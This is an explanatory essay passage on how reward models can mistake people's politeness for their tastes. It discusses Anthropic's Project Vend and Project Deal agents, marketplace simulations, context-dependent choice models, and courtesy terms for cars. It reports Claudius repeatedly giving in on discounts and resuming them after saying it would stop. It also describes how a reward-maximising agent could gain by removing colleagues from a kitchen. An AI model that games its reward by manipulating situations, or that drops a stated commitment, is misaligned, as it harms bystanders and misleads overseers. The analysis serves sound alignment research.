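Some deployed agents have given too much away. In 2025 an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius was told to make a profit. Customers persuaded it to offer discount codes and then to apply them to earlier quotes. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave away other items, including a tungsten cube. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

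Giving in to a customer who asks for a lower price looks like agreeableness, but consideration for others can't explain some of Claudius's other mistakes. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. Poor tools and poor attention to the business are more likely causes of these mistakes.

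In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, and had better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its prompt required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting. Its prices went up and weeks with a loss became rare. If Claudius had disliked high prices in themselves, showing it the costs should not have helped this much, although the newer models may account for part of the improvement.

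Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Much of the generosity had only changed form, as one would expect if both agents were eager to please. Stronger prompts later helped to curb unwise discounts, but by then customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so the prompts may explain only part of the improvement.

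### Agents that settle for the first offer

An agent buying for a user can fail without giving in to anyone. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation built mainly at Microsoft, customers' agents looked for businesses such as Mexican restaurants, asked about menus and services, and paid for one of the offers they received. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

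Weak search and a habit of settling early probably explain why the agents missed better meals more than restraint does, although the result for the user is similar. An agent that had learned to dislike the best meal would avoid it even when it was offered first, whereas these agents favoured whichever offer came first. The best models also came close to the best possible results with an ideal search system, and did much worse as the market grew. Agents that avoided good options on principle would have done badly under ideal search too.

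In Project Deal, the market for employees' belongings, Claude agents interviewed 69 employees and then traded for them without asking for approval. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

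Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. If trained politeness were holding the agents back, those instructions should have produced better deals. Anthropic doubts that the agents were just bad at following instructions, since one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its user's request. The advantage of the stronger model, Opus, over Haiku points to bargaining skill, although the two may also differ in how readily they concede.

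Users were poor at noticing the loss. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the set of deals Haiku made. Complaints from users would therefore be a weak safeguard against an agent that regularly passes over the best option.

No study of these games or deployments traces the behaviour to a reward model. Anthropic came closest. After both phases of Project Vend, it suggested that training Claude to be helpful had made it too accommodating, but it did not examine reward scores or change the training to test this. Even if Anthropic is right, this error would differ from mistaking restraint for dislike. Claudius gave in to customers' requests, whereas an agent that had mistaken restraint for dislike would leave the table seat empty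 on a train where nobody had asked for it.

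## Ways to keep restraint apart from taste

Choices made at parties determine only the sum of the cake chooser's two weights, $w$ for the liking for size and $v$ for the effect of company. To separate the two weights, a remedy has to add something else, such as choices from other situations or menus, answers to different questions, or an assumption about which norms people follow.

### The same slices with and without company

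A developer can offer the same slices to the same people with and without others waiting, as psychologists did with pens. This takes surprisingly few choices. Suppose the chooser, when alone, takes the larger of two slices nine times out of ten. Someone who didn't care about size would do that, or better, only about 1% of the time, so ten solitary choices are already good evidence of a liking for large slices. If the slices differ by one unit and $n$ is the number of solitary choices, the standard error of the fitted $w$ is about

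$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.9 \times 0.1}}.$$

With 100 solitary choices, $w$ is therefore 2.20, give or take 0.65. A million more party choices would not narrow that range, because they carry information only about $w + v$.

This method needs many choices because there are many possible situations. Others may be waiting or may have already eaten, they may or may not be watching, and the host may or may not have a second cake. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances combine into 1,024 situations, and collecting 100 choices in each would take 102,400 choices to learn about size alone. If each circumstance shifted the weight on size by a fixed amount, 11 situations and 1,100 choices would be enough. But the effects of circumstances rarely add up this simply. For most people, a waiting child affects the choice only if there is no second cake. The developer can also vary only the circumstances they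 think of.

A difference between choices made at home and at parties may also reflect who was observed in each place. If the people observed at home love large slices, the people observed at parties dislike them, and nobody is being polite, pooling their choices can give exactly the same weights as the choices of one polite person. Observing each person in both situations, or assigning situations at random, rules this out.

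Even then, $v$ measures the effect of company, which may not be the effect of manners, since some people lose their appetite in a crowd. It would help to add a third situation where others are waiting but the host serves the guest the large slice. If the guest enjoys it as much as at home, company hasn't changed the guest's taste. The guest makes no choice here, so the developer would have to ask for a rating. Extra solitary choices also can't correct for a guest who stays polite at home out of habit.

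To separate restraint from taste in a reward model built on a language model, a developer can include each pair of responses under several prompts that differ in who else is affected. To cover raters' own restraint, the developer would also have to record circumstances outside the prompt, such as who will see the ratings. Even this data may not be enough, since the small reward model trained on reversed length preferences mostly failed to learn a distinction that its data contained.

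### Scores that depend on the menu

Developers often have to work with choices that people have already made. If those choices come from varied menus, a model can let the score of each option depend on the others. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, use

$$r(x \mid C) = \sum_{z \in C,\; z \ne x} u_{xz},$$

where $u_{xz}$ is the amount that the presence of option $z$ adds to the score of option $x$. The Boltzmann formula then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.

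This is enough to reproduce the cake chooser's rule, at least on small plates. Suppose each slice gets a bonus for every other slice on the plate that is at least as large, and the bonus depends on the slice's own size: 1 point for size 1, 3 points for size 2 and 9 points for size 3. On the plate {1, 2, 3, 4}, the slices score 3, 6, 9 and 0, so size 3 wins. On {1, 2, 3}, they score 2, 3 and 0, so size 2 wins. On {2, 3, 3}, the small slice scores 6 and the large ones score 9 each, so size 3 wins.

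However, Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size cannot identify these numbers. On two-slice plates, for example, only the difference $u_{12} - u_{21}$ affects the choice between sizes 1 and 2, so a bonus for the small slice and a penalty for the large one fit equally well. Data on every pair and every set of three would be enough. For ten options, that means 45 pairs and 120 triples to determine 89 free numbers, whereas fixed scores have only 9. Preference datasets that contain only pairs therefore can't support this remedy, however large they are.

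The model finds menu effects in real data. Seshadri and colleagues applied it to 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 choices about shopping trips around San Francisco, and rejected the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. It also predicted the held-out fifth of the choices better than fixed scores did, and better than a mixture of several types of traveller with fixed scores. But few people choose how to travel out of politeness, so this shows that menu effects are detectable but leaves open whether such models can detect politeness.

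A model that treats every option separately can't score a new one. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, solve this by letting the average features of the menu change the weight on each feature:

$$\text{weights on menu } C = \theta + A\,\bar{x}_C.$$

$\theta$ holds the basic weights, $\bar{x}_C$ is the average of the options' features, and the matrix $A$ describes how each average changes each weight. In their illustration, a diner normally gives service speed and wine selection a weight of 1 each. When the diner chooses between two cheap restaurants, the weights become 2 for speed and 0 for wine, and when both are expensive, they become 0 for speed and 2 for wine. One pattern they found in real choices was that people offered oilier sushi were more averse to oiliness.

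With size as the only feature, this model can't reproduce the cake chooser's rule. Once the plate is fixed, the score is a straight line in size, so the highest score always goes to the largest or the smallest slice. Pairs cause trouble here as well. For slices $a$ and $b$, the difference in score is

$$\Big(\theta + A\,\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)(a-b) = \theta(a-b) + \frac{A}{2}(a^2-b^2),$$

which is exactly what a fixed taste of $\theta s + \tfrac{A}{2}s^2$ would produce. Two-slice plates therefore can't show whether the chooser is responding to the plate or has a fixed taste that bends with size. The model also grows quickly. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it would have about 16.8 million weights, and identifying them would take at least 4,097 menus with suitably different averages.

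Another difficulty is that different people see different menus. Tomlinson and Benson found that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had more stars. Perhaps seeing a page of luxury hotels makes travellers more willing to pay. Or perhaps people who are already willing to pay search for luxury hotels, in which case no individual's preferences changed. Tomlinson and Benson describe their findings as correlations and suggest follow-up experiments. Their second model, a mixture with one component per feature, has the same ambiguity, because the same formula can describe one person pulled in several directions or a population of different types.

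An experiment with randomly assigned menus would settle that question, but even a real menu effect may have a cause other than restraint. Psychologists have long known of the compromise effect, a tendency to favour the middle option. Someone who takes size 2 from {1, 2, 3} at a party because the middle seems safe will also take it at home, while someone who took it out of politeness will take size 3 at home. The menu model fits both people's party choices equally well, so the developer still needs choices from another situation.

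### Asking about features and menus

A person who leaves the large slice often knows why, so a developer could ask them. In Peng, Sun and colleagues' *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people compare two mushrooms that differ in up to six features, such as colour and smell. They say which mushroom they prefer, which colour, smell and so on they prefer, and describe in their own words what mattered. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant and swaps its values between the two mushrooms to make new training examples. For instance, if someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the method adds a comparison in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1).

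In simulations this produced more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. The 12 who answered questions about every feature found the task harder and took longer than the 12 who only compared mushrooms. The 12 who also wrote descriptions showed no reliable increase in difficulty, frustration or time, though an increase could easily go undetected in groups this small. None of the participants had any reason for restraint, because Peng and colleagues told them what made a mushroom tasty and asked them to apply those criteria.

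With cake, the extra question could recover the missing information, because the chooser takes the smaller slice but says that larger is better when asked about size alone. However, if the developer fits a single weight to both kinds of answer, they can cancel. A chooser who takes the smaller slice 80% of the time and names the larger size as better 80% of the time gets a weight of zero when the two kinds of answer count equally. The network used by Peng and colleagues first learns a score for each feature and then a weight on each score, so it could give larger sizes a higher feature score and still put a negative weight on that score in the total. The feature score would then reflect the chooser's liking for larger slices, but the total would still be higher for the small slice, so an assistant serving someone alone would have to use the feature score instead.

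The swapping step could make the misreading worse. If someone choosing between slices of cake with six features says that only size mattered, the method can turn one polite choice into 31 extra comparisons that favour the smaller slice. If they say instead that other people were waiting, their explanation doesn't match any feature of the slices. The explanation may also be shaped by manners, since a guest who leaves the last slice out of politeness may claim to be full for the same reason.

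Instead of asking about features, a developer can ask which menu people would like to choose from. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, does this for people who face temptation, using a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. In this model, a person first picks a menu, perhaps by choosing a restaurant, and later picks an item from it. Each item has a *commitment utility* $c$, which is its value if it is the only thing on the menu, and a *temptation utility* $t$. The person takes the item with the highest $c + t$, but values the whole menu $A$ at

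$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[c(x) + t(x)] - \max_{x \in A}\, t(x).$$

The subtracted term means that a tempting item can lower the value of a menu. Two dieters with opposite commitment utilities show why this matters:

| | Salad ($c + t$) | Cake ($c + t$) | Takes, given both | Value of salad-only menu | Value of menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dieter | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Cake | 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
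| Second dieter | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Cake | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Two dieters may both eat the cake, though only one of them would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve any. Milli proves that whatever items a person has chosen, someone with exactly the opposite commitment utilities could have made the same choices. Comparisons between menus remove this ambiguity, and the number required is manageable. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but these fall into at most 55 groups. The person is indifferent between menus in the same group, so an algorithm only has to sort the groups.

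Milli doesn't apply this formula to politeness, but it carries over if $t$ represents the influence of manners. For the garden party guest, the comfortable chair has $c = 5$ and $t = -3$, because taking it would be embarrassing, and the ordinary chair has $c = 3$ and $t = 0$. Given both, the guest sits in the ordinary chair, and the menu is worth 3. If the host assigns the comfortable chair, the menu contains only that chair and is worth 5. Asking whether the guest would rather choose a chair or be given the comfortable one therefore shows that the guest likes the comfortable chair more, even though they would choose the ordinary one.

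Asking whether a guest would take the comfortable chair if the host offered it would not reveal the taste of someone who holds back because another guest would go without. That person would decline even then, so the developer would also have to specify that nobody else wants the chair. Comparing the answers could still help an agent that chooses on someone's behalf tell an embarrassed guest from a concerned one. This approach relies on people predicting their own behaviour correctly, as the model assumes they do. The recovery results are theorems about such people, and nobody seems to have tested them in social situations like this one.

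### Counting what other people lose

Another approach is to give the system a reason for restraint, so that it has no need to learn a substitute for one. Self-driving cars that minimise only their own costs can become aggressive. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, therefore add a courtesy term, which measures how much the car's behaviour increases another driver's cost. With a weight $\lambda$ on courtesy, the car minimises

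$$\text{its own cost} + \lambda \times (\text{increase in the other driver's cost}).$$

Suppose a tight merge carries a penalty of 2 for the car and 3 for the driver behind, who has to brake. A wider merge carries a penalty of 3 for the car and 0.5 for the other driver. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 5 and 3.5, so the car merges wide. On an empty road, the other driver's term is zero, so the car merges tightly because 2 is less than 3. A car that had learned to dislike tight merges from watching polite drivers would still merge wide on the empty road.

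Sun and colleagues found that cars with a courtesy term in their reward function leave more space when merging in front of a person, and that the term helps explain how people drive in recorded traffic. The second result suggests that ordinary driving includes consideration for others, and that a model without a courtesy term has to attribute this consideration to something else.

Courtesy can also mean not disturbing other people's plans. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compares how the other driver would probably behave with and without the car present, and gives a courtesy reward of $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two. Suppose the other driver would brake 10% of the time on a clear road and 50% of the time after the car cuts in. Then $D$ is about 0.37 and the reward is 0.69, compared with 1 if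 the driver's behaviour were unchanged. This method avoids estimating how badly the other driver fares after the car cuts in, but it lowers the reward for every change of plan, even one that suits the other driver. It also misses any loss that a person accepts without reacting.

For an assistant serving cake, a courtesy term would measure what the next person loses. The next person loses nothing when someone takes one of two equally large slices, or buys the largest television from a shop that has fifty of them in stock. The term covers both cases without a rule about taking the largest item.

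An assistant that weighs its user's gain against other people's losses can still go badly wrong if it measures loss crudely. Suppose it divides 12 units of cake between its user and six colleagues, and counts each unit the same whoever eats it. Every unit the user gets is a unit the colleagues lose, so a user's share of $s$ scores $s - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the colleagues' loss. With $\lambda = 0.9$ the assistant gives the user the whole cake, and with $\lambda = 1.1$ it gives the user none. The result is much more sensible if each extra unit matters less to someone who already has plenty. If a slice of size $s$ is worth $\sqrt{s}$ to whoever eats it and $\lambda = 1$, the assistant cuts seven equal slices.

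It is harder to find out what others lose. The assistant needs to know how much the colleagues want cake, but they are polite too. If it learns their tastes from parties where they left the large slices alone, it will conclude that they lose little when its user takes one, and the courtesy term will repeat the misreading it was supposed to prevent. Some norms also have little to do with anyone's loss. People may leave the last mango for the oldest person at the table even if that person never eats mangoes, and a courtesy term gives an assistant no reason to follow that custom.

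### Giving norms their own place

Several researchers think the mistake is treating norms as preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs these evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. For the cake chooser, one evaluation would rank the slices by how good they are to eat and another by how considerate it is to take them. The first ranking would still include the person's liking for large slices, whatever the result of the weighing.

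Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim to follow the norms appropriate to a role, such as that of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this, because raters usually judge how helpful or harmless a response is, not how much they personally would like it. Developers should then describe the resulting score as a measure of good assistance, not of anyone's personal tastes.

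They also warn that when rewards depend on the situation, an agent that adds up its reward over time has an incentive to bring about whichever situations give the highest reward. With the cake weights $w = 2.20$ and $v = -4.39$, the best slice on a plate of {1, 2} scores 4.40 when the user is alone and −2.19 in company, so the agent gains about 6.6 points if it gets the colleagues out of the kitchen before it serves the cake. The choice data don't support this gap, because adding 100 points to every score in company would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. With those added points, the agent would instead gain by inviting people in.

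Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider agents that compare outcomes only when the outcomes involve the same sequence of situations. If such an agent were serving food in a kitchen, it would try to give the right slice to whoever was there, but would have no preference about who that was. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make large systems work this way.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which record what a value or norm is for and how it relates to others. They object that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or other people's expectations, just as someone who holds back from a large slice of cake looks the same as someone who finds large slices sickly. They think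 written principles don't solve this either, because a phrase such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what helpfulness requires in a new case.

Edelman and colleagues describe a technique that would look for norms by finding collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. If party guests with very different appetites all leave the last slice, a shared norm is a better explanation than a shared distaste. However, the learner needs some prior information about those appetites, because data from the party alone could equally mean that nobody wanted the last slice.

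Edelman and colleagues also have a different aim. They mainly want to protect values and norms from contamination by tastes and fads, while an assistant choosing a cake for someone at home needs to know that person's tastes. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The best-developed example is a method of interviewing people about what they pay attention to in difficult decisions. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and its result fair, which is evidence that people accept the method but not that it can separate restraint from taste.

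*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further and models people without rewards. It treats a person as something like a language model that completes a pattern by answering what a person like this does in a situation like this. In the paper's example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If her memory also includes a friend's request to save the apple, she likely eats the banana instead. Her memory still includes the sentence saying that she likes apples, so the restraint has not overwritten the taste.

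But the example starts with the taste already written down, whereas a reward model has to infer it. If the only memory were that Alice ate the banana, the same process might well add that she dislikes apples. The theory also predicts what people do, which may differ from what they want done for them, as it does for the garden party guest. Leibo and colleagues also argue that most norms work automatically and that people often can't explain them. To the extent this is true, asking people for their reasons will reveal less than a developer might hope.

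A simpler view than all these proposals is that a reward is good enough if its inputs are rich enough. The formula $ws + vsc$ already separates liking from the effect of company, and another input can mark which slice is the largest on the plate. Reward models can also learn to use a description of the situation, as the one trained on reversed preferences did. Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories may explain many of the same facts as their own theory, which they prefer mainly because it is simpler. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward is adequate for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

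Storing norms separately from tastes adds no information by itself, so it can't make up for data that all come from parties. The separation becomes useful once other evidence has established both the norm and the taste. Suppose an office starts ordering two cakes, so nobody needs to leave the last large slice. A developer who has stored the norm separately can switch it off and keep the taste. A large network that produces a single score may make the same adjustment if the prompt mentions the second cake, but the developer would have to test whether it does.
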